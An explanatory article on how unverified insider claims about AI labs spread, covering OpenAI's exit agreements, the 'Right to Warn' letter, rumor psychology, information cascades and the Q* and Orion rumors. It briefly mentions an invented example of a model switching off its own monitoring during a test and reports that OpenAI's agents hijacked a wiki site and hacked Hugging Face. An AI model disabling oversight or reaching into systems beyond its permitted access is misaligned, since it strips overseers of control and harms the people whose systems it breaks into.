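# Unverified insider claims about AI labs: how they spread and what they do to public trust

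## What is an unverified insider narrative, and why do AI labs produce so many?

An unverified insider narrative is an account, by someone with first-hand access to an organization's work, that nobody has yet checked against independent evidence. The insider may be a current or former employee, a contractor or a board member. In the AI industry, these accounts often concern OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google DeepMind, which all build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The accounts are usually about a secret model far ahead of the public ones, a danger that management has kept quiet, or a hidden motive behind a firing or a product launch.

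### Rumor, leak, disclosure, conspiracy theory

People often use these four terms loosely, but one episode at OpenAI in May 2024 provides an example of each. Several prominent researchers had just left the company, and former staff were not talking. Outsiders wondered whether the researchers had resigned over "some secret and dangerous new OpenAI project", as the journalist Kelsey Piper put it in Vox, in a passage reprinted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024). That was a *rumor*, a circulating claim that nobody has confirmed or disproved. OpenAI's exit paperwork then reached Vox through a *leak*, an unauthorized release of a company's documents or information. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to investigate the exit terms. That was a *whistleblower disclosure*,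 in which an insider tells a regulator, the press or the public about suspected wrongdoing or danger. An employee who sends a newspaper internal documents about a danger has both leaked and blown the whistle.

A *conspiracy theory* explains events as the result of a group's secret plan. The claim that former OpenAI staff were silent because the company had secretly arranged it fits that definition, and its core proved true. Philosophers dispute what else the label should imply, but that question is separate from whether a given theory is true.

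An unverified claim is one that nobody has confirmed, though it may be true. The claim that OpenAI had forbidden former staff to criticize it was correct, but it was unverified until Piper saw the contract. An uncheckable claim is one that outsiders cannot currently test, because the evidence is secret or private or because the claim is about the future. It can become checkable when a document comes out.

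A denial does not make an unverified claim false either. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Readers then had conflicting statements from two interested parties and no test records to check them against.

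### Four kinds of statement in one story

Kokotajlo's phrase describes what his colleagues believed and leaves open what he saw himself. Insider stories usually mix several kinds of statement, and listeners tend to hear them all as testimony. In an invented example, an employee says, "I watched our new model switch off its own monitoring in a test, most of my team thinks we can't control it, management is hiding this to protect the share sale, and within two years it will cause a disaster."

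| Part of the sentence | Kind of statement | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I watched our new model switch off its own monitoring in a test" | What the person saw | Test logs; someone else who was present; a rerun by an outside evaluator |
| "most of my team thinks we can't control it" | What colleagues believe | An anonymous poll of the whole team; messages the team wrote at the time |
| "management is hiding this to protect the share sale" | What the person infers | Dated emails or minutes in which managers give their reasons; how they treated similar results when no sale was near |
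| "within two years it will cause a disaster" | What the person predicts | The next two years, provided the speaker has said what counts as a disaster |

The observation is the easiest part to verify, though logs might confirm that the monitoring was turned off without showing whether testers had prompted the model to turn it off. A poll can establish only what the team thinks. If all forty members formed their view from the same test, their agreement adds little evidence that they are right beyond the test itself. Sources are independent only if they did not get their information from one another or from the same origin.

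Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. That is a lot of sources for the claim that the fear exists, but we can't tell from that number how many separate observations the fear is based on.

Inferences cause the most trouble in retelling, because speakers tend to state them in the same tone as their observations. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The objection and the firing are events, but the claim that one caused the other is an inference, and the order of events fits both that claim and OpenAI's explanation. Outsiders who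 do not want to wait to see whether a prediction comes true can look for a smaller, earlier event that the same reasoning implies.

### Why AI labs are fertile ground

Unlike a carmaker's critics, who can buy the car, critics of an AI lab often cannot access the model they are discussing, because the strongest models are unreleased. Axios' *We've been warned* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to break into widely used operating systems and browsers, to somewhat more than 40 organizations. Everyone else had to trust the company's description or an insider's.

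The companies also control most of the test evidence, and they have been publishing less about their models. Axios cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, which found that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The index scores developers out of 100 on how openly they document their models. Late disclosure makes this worse. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that the public learned of it only from independent researchers. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company gave two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for six days. One confirmed case of late disclosure makes every later story about an undisclosed incident more plausible, including the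 false ones.

Money also affects what insiders say. Business Insider notes that equity, a stake in the company, often makes up most of a technology employee's pay. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at any time, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. They have also signed confidentiality terms. Those who do speak will therefore probably do so anonymously, vaguely, or after leaving, when their knowledge has begun to go out of date. But equity also gives employees a reason to talk, since claims about a startlingly powerful model can raise the value of their own shares. A suspicious listener can therefore use equity to explain away both an insider's silence and an insider's excitement.

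Finally, investors and officials are ready to act on claims about AI. Public software companies lost $2 trillion in value over ten weeks in early 2026 as investors worked out which tasks the latest models might take over. Axios adds that viral essays about AI's future, some closer to fiction than forecasting, sometimes moved markets. Stories of danger similarly influence officials. Nolan reports that by early October 2026, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. People therefore have reason to speak before anyone can check their claims, whether they want to influence a share price or a law, or sincerely see a danger.

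### OpenAI's exit agreements

Exit paperwork that Vox published in May 2024 showed how far OpenAI had gone to control what its former staff could say. Since at least 2017, the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Under later versions, those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer had told Vox such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

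Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, but most others signed. In two cases Piper reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to decide. When one man declined and hired a lawyer, the company stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

After the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Within days Vox published documents with executives' signatures on them. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed papers containing the provisions on taking back equity. Altman's signature is good evidence that the provisions reached him, but weaker evidence that he read them or knew how staff were using them,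 and the dispute over what he knew has continued. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a 2025 court filing of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov could have heard what Altman told the staff, but he would have to infer or document what Altman knew.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and Kwon apologized, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release was hard to verify. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released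 them. One former employee wrote in the comments that he was unsure whether he could mention the release email, because he still had a duty to conceal that the agreement had ever existed, so he had to write back and ask for permission.

It is uncertain how much criticism the agreements suppressed. Another commenter, a former OpenAI employee by then working at METR, had signed one and could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. The commenter thought ordinary confidentiality terms restrained people more because they cover anything an employee has observed internally, so a ban on disparagement further restricts only criticism based on public information. The lasting damage was that after May 2024, outsiders could no longer take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no serious complaints, as they had been able to for years.

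### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it concerns illegal acts, and many of the risks they had in mind were not yet regulated.

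The signatories asked the companies to drop bans on risk-related criticism, support a culture of open criticism, and set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other channels have failed. They accepted that trade secrets deserve protection and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

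Platformer found the letter short on detail. It described no specific incident, and the only concrete complaint in the press coverage was about Bing. Platformer's writer predicted that readers would interpret the letter to fit what they already thought about AI risk. The signatories said they were not free to give details, which is plausible given what Vox had published a few weeks before. But someone with nothing specific to report could say the same, so their explanation is not evidence that the missing details are alarming.

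### What has changed since

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy limited to breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, described that policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version that treats AI safety as a separate category. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version wholly or partly met eight of the group's 13 recommendations, but found no binding language to support the promise not to retaliate. At that point, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no such policy.

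OpenAI's confidentiality terms still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI, 2026). Insiders are often not allowed to show the material that would prove a warning, such as test results or details of a model.

Bans on criticism also persist. Some DeepMind employees in London have contracts that forbid them to criticize Google even after they leave, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google says that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires. Staff want the clause removed from existing contracts as well. One of them said that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people," a remark repeated in Wilkins's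 *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked like "they're firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, declined to take a view because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. If the company's account is right, this was a leak. Whether it was also a whistleblower disclosure depends on what they shared and who received it, and Nolan reported that neither OpenAI nor the researchers had made those details public.

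### Trust in a company, a speaker and a warning

Arguments about such cases often confuse trust in a company, trust in a speaker, and trust in a warning. Trusting a company means expecting it to keep its commitments and tell the public what they need to know. Trusting a speaker means expecting the person to be sincere and in a position to know. Trusting a warning means judging its content likely enough to act on. A survey about confidence in AI companies measures the first kind of trust and provides little evidence of whether respondents believe any particular warning.

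Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is a good reason to think he is sincere, but it isn't evidence that his forecasts are correct, since sincere people often forecast badly. Similarly, the exit agreements gave the public good reason to trust OpenAI less, but they were not evidence for the rumor that researchers had resigned over a secret and dangerous project. If anything, they weakened the case for the rumor, because they provided another explanation for why nobody was talking.

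## Why do rumors start and spread when facts are withheld?

When researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024, outsiders who could not learn why came up with their own explanations. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the Second World War, when rumors about military losses and shortages worried governments. In the best-known account, *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman argued that people trade rumors about things that matter to them when the evidence is unclear.

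### The basic law of rumor

Allport and Postman put this into a formula, which they called the basic law of rumor:

R ~ i × a

In the formula R ~ i × a, R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two factors are multiplied, a rumor stops if either one is zero. For example, a hypothetical rumor about layoffs scores 8 out of 10 for importance and 5 for ambiguity, which gives 40. If the company publishes the list of jobs it will cut, ambiguity and the product both drop to 0, although the staff care as much as before. If the factors were added instead, the result would be 8 and the rumor would continue. Similarly, few people trade rumors about who supplies an office's printer paper, however little they know about it, because the subject doesn't matter to them.

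Allport had some evidence that official facts can weaken a rumor. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, recount a study of students' beliefs about Pearl Harbor. Before President Roosevelt addressed the subject, 69% of one group thought that American losses were greater than the government had stated. Five days later, after the address, 46% of a comparable group thought so. But a statement reduces ambiguity only for people who trust whoever makes it, and nearly half of the students still disbelieved the official account.

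The evidence on importance is mixed. In the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani describes a 1948 study of a housing project where residents were saying that a community worker who wanted to open a nursery school was a communist. Among residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard the rumor, compared with 28% of the others. That fits the law, though parents of small children probably also talked to one another more. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) tested the point more directly by planting a rumor, and found that people passed it on far more when the issue was important. But Zubiaga and colleagues cite two other studies in which people spread the least important rumors most. Perhaps people are more careful about what they repeat when a mistake would be serious.

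Nobody has shown that the two factors multiply. Allport and Postman adapted the formula from earlier work rather than deriving it from data on rumors, and they gave neither factor a unit of measurement. Shibutani wrote that the exact relationship had "never been demonstrated", but accepted that the formula identifies the important variables.

Twitter data give some support to the idea that ambiguity helps rumors spread. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, used about 2 million tweets to measure how often 123 stories flared up again after they first appeared. They counted a story as ambiguous if fact-checkers had rated it mostly false, mixed or mostly true. Ambiguity predicted a story's return better than falsehood did. A statistical model with ambiguity alone was 6.6 times as likely as one with falsehood alone. However, even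 their best model explained less than 7% of the variation between stories. The fact-checkers' ratings may also differ from how unclear the evidence looked to people at the time.

### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman also ran experiments on how stories change. One person looked at a picture and described it from memory to a second person, who had not seen it. The second described it to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings.

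They described three changes. In *leveling*, a story loses details and becomes shorter and easier to tell. In *sharpening*, people select a few details to keep and pass on. In *assimilation*, the story drifts toward what the tellers already expect. One picture showed an ambulance carrying boxes marked as TNT, but people often reported that it carried medical supplies. In another, a white man held a razor, but after several retellings people remembered the man with the razor as Black, according to *Spreading Rumors*, a Macmillan textbook page on the experiment.

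If insider claims change in the same way, qualifiers are probably among the first details people drop. "Some employees believed" makes the story longer and less dramatic, so someone retelling it may keep the alleged event but leave out the phrase that shows it was hearsay.

Critics objected that listeners in these laboratory chains could not do most of what people do with a rumor, such as ask questions, compare versions or check it. Several researchers found much less distortion in real settings. Schachter and Burdick planted a rumor in a girls' school that linked some missing examinations to four students the principal had abruptly taken out of class. The rumor circulated without any sign of distortion. Theodore Caplow, who studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the war, found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard,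 and they stopped passing rumors through people who had proved unreliable.

Real rumors do not always get shorter. After the murder of a 15-year-old girl, the researchers Warren Peterson and Noel Gist watched townspeople build a case against a man she had babysat for. They added stories about his marriage and his absence from a party at the time of the crime. Shibutani thought that rumors could both shorten and grow, since each item may become more concise while people add new ones around it.

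The school rumor was short and was about people the students knew, so it was easier to remember than a crowded picture. The laboratory results therefore apply best when people repeat a complicated account from memory and cannot consult the person who gave it.

### Rumor as group problem solving

Shibutani saw a rumor as something a group composes when it needs to understand a situation and official news falls short. He treated distortion as a side issue. People pool what they have seen, interpret it in light of what they already believe, and settle on the version that seems most plausible. Anything that holds up news, such as censorship or a flood, therefore produces rumors. He added that when people know about the censorship, they want unofficial news even more. On that account, OpenAI's exit agreements would have encouraged rumors once they became public, regardless of what they had kept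 hidden.

Sincere people can reach a false conclusion this way. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in 1914 had expected no resistance, and the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They explained the attacks by recalling the French irregulars of 1870, and came to believe that priests were inciting civilians to murder. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* describes a milder example from Washington State. Residents of Bellingham found small pits in their windshields and wondered whether vandals, sand fleas or cosmic rays had caused them. People in nearby towns then checked their own windshields and found pits too. Within a week, drivers around Seattle, 145 kilometers away, were reporting damage, and some suspected fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The pits were real, but people noticed them because they had started inspecting their windshields.

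Shibutani concluded from many case studies that a rumor's accuracy depends on how excited people are. When excitement is mild, they talk through established networks, judge reports critically, and end up reasonably close to the truth. In a catastrophe or a mob, they accept what fits the mood and act on reports they would otherwise question.

In a 2004 paper, the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia coded archived online discussions of rumors statement by statement. The largest group of statements, 29%, were attempts to make sense of the situation. The discussions typically moved through four stages. Someone introduced the rumor, people offered information, they discussed it, and then they either resolved the question or lost interest. In *Rumor Psychology* (2007), DiFonzo and Bordia linked the spread of rumors to uncertainty about things that matter to people, a feeling of having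 little control, and anxiety, which makes people less critical. They also argued that rumors inside organizations are often accurate, especially where colleagues know one another and can check what they hear. This suggests that a rumor among a lab's own staff is more likely to be right than the same rumor among outsiders, who can't check it with colleagues.

Strangers online seem to be worse at telling true rumors from false ones. Zubiaga and colleagues examined 330 Twitter conversations about rumors from nine news events, including the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris. Users tended to support a rumor before it was confirmed or disproved, whether it was true or false. They distinguished true rumors from false ones much better once evidence arrived. News organizations and other well-regarded accounts tried to post well-supported statements, but these often turned out to be unverified and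 led to false rumors.

True rumors also tended to be resolved sooner than false ones, so in ordinary news, a rumor that stays unresolved for a long time becomes somewhat more likely to be false. That inference is weaker for AI labs, because secrecy can keep a true rumor unresolved just as long.

### Information cascades

Discussion can improve a rumor only if people share what they know, but they often share only their conclusion, for instance by reposting a claim without giving a reason. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that when people can see earlier choices but not the information behind them, it can be rational for each person to copy those choices instead of using their own information. This copying is called an *information cascade*.

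Suppose a rumor is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide in turn whether to endorse or reject it publicly. Each has a private hint that points to the right answer 60% of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence exactly balanced tosses a coin, as in the basic model.

1. Ana goes first. She has only her own hint, so she follows it.
2. Ben sees Ana's choice and can work out her hint. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
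3. Carla sees both choices. If Ana and Ben disagreed, their choices cancel out and Carla follows her own hint, as Ana did. If both endorsed the rumor, Carla endorses it too, even if her hint points the other way. Her hint cancels Ana's, and Ben's choice tips the balance. With Ana's endorsement in front of him, Ben would have endorsed a true rumor 80% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. Carla therefore puts the odds at 8 to 7 in the rumor's favor, or 53%.
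4. Dev learns nothing from Carla's endorsement, because she would have endorsed the rumor whatever her hint was. He is in the same position as she was, so he endorses it as well, and so does everyone after him.

The table gives the possible results of Ana's and Ben's choices when the rumor is in fact false.

| Ana's hint | Ben's hint | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 16% | Both endorse it, and a wrong cascade starts |
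| Wrong | Right | 24% | Coin toss: 12% wrong cascade, 12% no cascade yet |
| Right | Wrong | 24% | Coin toss: 12% right cascade, 12% no cascade yet |
| Right | Right | 36% | Both reject it, and a right cascade starts |

After two people, the chance of a wrong cascade is 28% and the chance of a right one is 48%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the next two people start afresh with the same chances. About 37% of cascades therefore end on the wrong answer, which is 28 / (28 + 48). If hints are right with probability p, that share is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

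So a crowd in a cascade is right 63% of the time, hardly better than one person with one hint. If 101 people revealed their hints and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. The cascade figure is based on people with balanced evidence tossing a coin. If they trusted their own hint instead, the share of wrong cascades would fall to 16 / (16 + 36), or about 31%.

By the same arithmetic, a cascade leads the crowd to endorse a true rumor 63% of the time and reject it 37% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. In this example, the chance that ten people decide without starting one is below 0.1%. Once a cascade starts, a million more endorsements add no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, so an insider could have an outsized effect.

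Beliefs that rest on so little evidence are easy to overturn. In the model, public information slightly weaker than a single person's hint is enough to make people use their own hints again. When hints are 75% accurate, 81% of cascades are right after 1,000 people. That rises to 86% with an average of one public release of information in that time, and to 98% with an average of ten. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found sizable drops in engagement after notes appeared on false posts. This fits with cascades being fragile, but it doesn't show whether readers had been copying one another.

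Unlike Ana and Ben, real people can explain their reasons to one another, and some have far better information than others. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) conclude that learning from others can either pool information efficiently or block learning altogether. The outcome depends largely on whether people share their evidence or only their conclusions.

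### Availability cascades

In Ana's case, people can go along with a claim while privately doubting it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes an *availability cascade*, a process that also changes what people believe. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When they hear a claim more often, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often too.

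Kuran and Sunstein added a social motive, which is that some people repeat a popular claim, or keep quiet about their doubts, to protect their reputation. In *Cascade Effects*, Neill distinguishes these reputational cascades from informational ones, where people only want to get the answer right, as in laboratory games where they guess in turn which urn a ball came from. A researcher who hears no colleague object to a rumor about a company might conclude that nobody doubts it, when several are staying silent for fear of looking naive or disloyal. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", people who deliberately keep a claim in the public eye. These people may be sincere and may be right, and repetition makes true warnings more plausible too.

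Experiments support the idea that repetition helps rumors spread. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports that participants were more willing to share statements they had seen before than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Overall, they still shared true statements more than false ones, so the results don't show that people prefer false claims.

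### Do false claims spread further than true ones?

The best-known evidence on how rumors spread comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study covers about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked rumors, which about 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times between 2006 and 2017. Here a *cascade* means one original tweet and all its retweets, whatever people's reasons for retweeting. Six fact-checking organizations rated the rumors and agreed on 95 to 98% of the verdicts.

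True rumors rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumors took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to form a chain of ten successive retweets. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood, even after the researchers controlled for differences between the accounts that posted first. People who spread false rumors had fewer followers, so popular accounts did not explain the gap. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results.

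Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that false rumors spread partly because they are novel. They differed more than true rumors from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. Sharing news can also raise a person's standing by showing that they have access to inside information. That would apply especially to rumors about AI labs. However, the study could not show that novelty caused the retweets.

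The sample included only claims that someone thought worth fact-checking, which leaves out most ordinary true news. To test for this bias, the researchers had three students check another 13,240 cascades that the fact-checking organizations had not covered, and the results were nearly identical. But an earlier, smaller study of Facebook found that true rumors got more shares than false ones.

Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Because a cascade of 10,000 retweets will usually be deeper and broader than one of 100, whatever it is about, they compared true and false cascades of the same size. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared, though false cascades were still larger overall. Together, the two papers show that false rumors in this sample were more contagious but traveled in much the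 same way as true ones. People therefore can't tell from a cascade's shape alone whether the claim is false.

Later studies only partly agree. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets and still found differences between true and false rumors when cascade size was held fixed. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that, in Chilean Twitter data from the 2019 protests and the pandemic, false content grew as large in two hours as true content did in six.

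In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta to study about 1 billion posts that US adults had shared around the 2020 election. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than posts overall. Among posts with at least 100 shares, the false ones averaged 682 shares, against 919 for all posts. False posts also spread through longer chains of users, even when compared with posts that had the same number of shares. The researchers think Facebook's moderation rules probably explain much of this, because the rules restricted Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods but did less about individual users. Most posts in the comparison group had not been fact-checked, so the study did not compare false claims with true ones.

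The Facebook researchers could see whose post each user had shared. But Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to reconstruct the chain of shares. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

The platform may also give false claims part of their advantage. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking system that X, formerly Twitter, made public in 2023. The system adds up the likes, retweets and replies it predicts for a post, so enough likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. In simulations, low-credibility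 tweets lost exposure when the system promoted only posts with enough predicted replies or quotes. However, Li and Gao judged the credibility of the source, not the truth of each claim, so their simulations can't show how X would treat a true rumor from a source with a poor reputation.

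## How does a claim about an AI lab travel from insider to headline?

Rumors about AI models tend to follow a regular route on X. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* traced it in August 2026, as fans tried to guess when Anthropic and OpenAI would release their next models.

### From a leak account to everyone

A claim often starts with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers that Axios considers reliable. Kim Isenberg, who posts as "Chubby" to more than 130,000 followers, is usually the first to repeat it. Then an AI writer, an investor or a chief executive guesses at what it means. Other people add their own theories, and the original post becomes hard to find among them.

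The people at each step probably want different things. "Leo" has a reputation for accuracy that depends on its leaks being correct. Isenberg's followers want news quickly, and an aggregator who names the source can blame the source for a mistake. Investors and executives who comment show that they are close to the labs, and if they guess wrong, they can say they were only speculating. Ordinary users enjoy taking part, and few people will remember their predictions. So as the audience grows, the people passing the claim on have less to lose if it is false.

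A claim can also change as it spreads. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had already trained a model named Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. About a day later, AI news accounts were sharing the theory with siren emojis, and one commenter was predicting a release before the end of the year. Patel's theory, as Axios reported it, included no release date.

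Some of these leaks don't come from insiders. Tibor Blaho, who has 39,400 followers, finds unreleased features by reverse engineering software that the companies have already made available. Other people can check his findings by examining the same software, but they can't check an employee's tip that way. People who read the claim in a headline will rarely know whether it came from software or an employee.

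Employees also feed the rumors, sometimes without meaning to. When an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding tool, people searched the post for clues to the release date of the next model, Astra, and some used numerology. A hint lets an employee share excitement without breaching a confidentiality agreement. But outsiders can't reliably tell a hint from an ordinary remark, and vaguer posts fit more theories.

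### Q* and the letter to the board

The best-known rumor of this kind began when OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, without saying exactly why. By the following Monday, Fast Company had published a story about a theory popular on X that OpenAI's researchers were secretly closer than anyone knew to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. The Pixel Envy blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* complained that the story's only source was the theory on X.

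Two days later, a Reuters report seemed to confirm the theory. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported, citing two anonymous people, that several researchers had warned the board by letter of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-Star".

The full story was more cautious than its opening. The reporters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who had supposedly written it did not respond. The sources described the letter as "one factor among a longer list of grievances". Only one of them described what Q* could do, saying it could solve grade-school math problems with vast computing resources. That person said some people at OpenAI believed Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. Reuters could not verify what Q* could do. The New Zealand broadcaster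 RNZ reprinted the Reuters story as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), leaving out the original headline's "sources say".

The wording of the main claim also shifted. In an early copy on an Australian trade site, the researchers "sent" the board a letter, while in the copy RNZ ran about two hours later, they "wrote a letter to the board". The later wording leaves open whether the letter reached the board.

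Other outlets varied in how much of the caution they kept. Hetzner (2023), in Fortune, kept the uncertainty, writing that a potential breakthrough "may have contributed" to the firing. IBTimes UK, in *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*, presented one factor on a list as the whole motive, writing that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him from releasing a "humanity-threatening AI model". Reuters had not reported that Altman was about to release Q*.

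Other outlets' sources soon contradicted Reuters' account. One person told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing. Then The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who also denied that a letter had arrived and were not sure anyone had written one. Two sources therefore supported Reuters' account of the letter and two or three disputed it, depending on whether The Verge's source was also one of The Messenger's.

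OpenAI didn't settle the matter. One of Reuters' sources said that the executive Mira Murati acknowledged both Q* and a letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson said that Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

Pixel Envy pointed out that the argument over the letter did not depend on whether OpenAI had made a breakthrough. Two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic that Q* existed and that OpenAI had applied it to math problems, but doubted it was impressive enough to cause existential dread. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the company had renamed the project Strawberry. That September OpenAI released o1, which press reports identified as the product of Strawberry. It was the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The source who saw promise in grade-school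 math was therefore right about the direction of the research.

The supposed link between Q* and Altman's firing has held up less well. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, had read in full the memos that board member Ilya Sutskever sent to the board. In StationLM's podcast transcript *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), Marantz described the memos and said the firing "wasn't one thing" but an accumulation of small details, in which people felt that Altman was telling contradictory stories to different groups. Concern about Q* could have been among those details, but his account makes it seem unlikely that a single alarming discovery led to the firing. Silicon Valley had meanwhile turned speculation about the firing into a meme, "What did Ilya see?"

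### Orion, the model that Altman called fake news

On October 24, 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a new frontier model, Orion, by December. Other technology sites repeated the story, and some suggested that the model would be comparable to GPT-5. Altman called the report "fake news". A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had no plans to release a model code-named Orion that year.

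Fact Crescendo's *OpenAI is NOT launching a new AI model called “Orion” in December!* concluded that these statements thoroughly refuted the rumor. That was correct about the December date, but the spokesperson had not denied that Orion existed. In February 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's next model would be GPT-4.5, which the company had called Orion internally. OpenAI released it later that month.

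The Verge was right about the model and its code name, but the date it gave was about two months too early and the comparison with GPT-5 was wrong. Readers who took "fake news" to mean that Orion did not exist were more misled than those who believed the original report.

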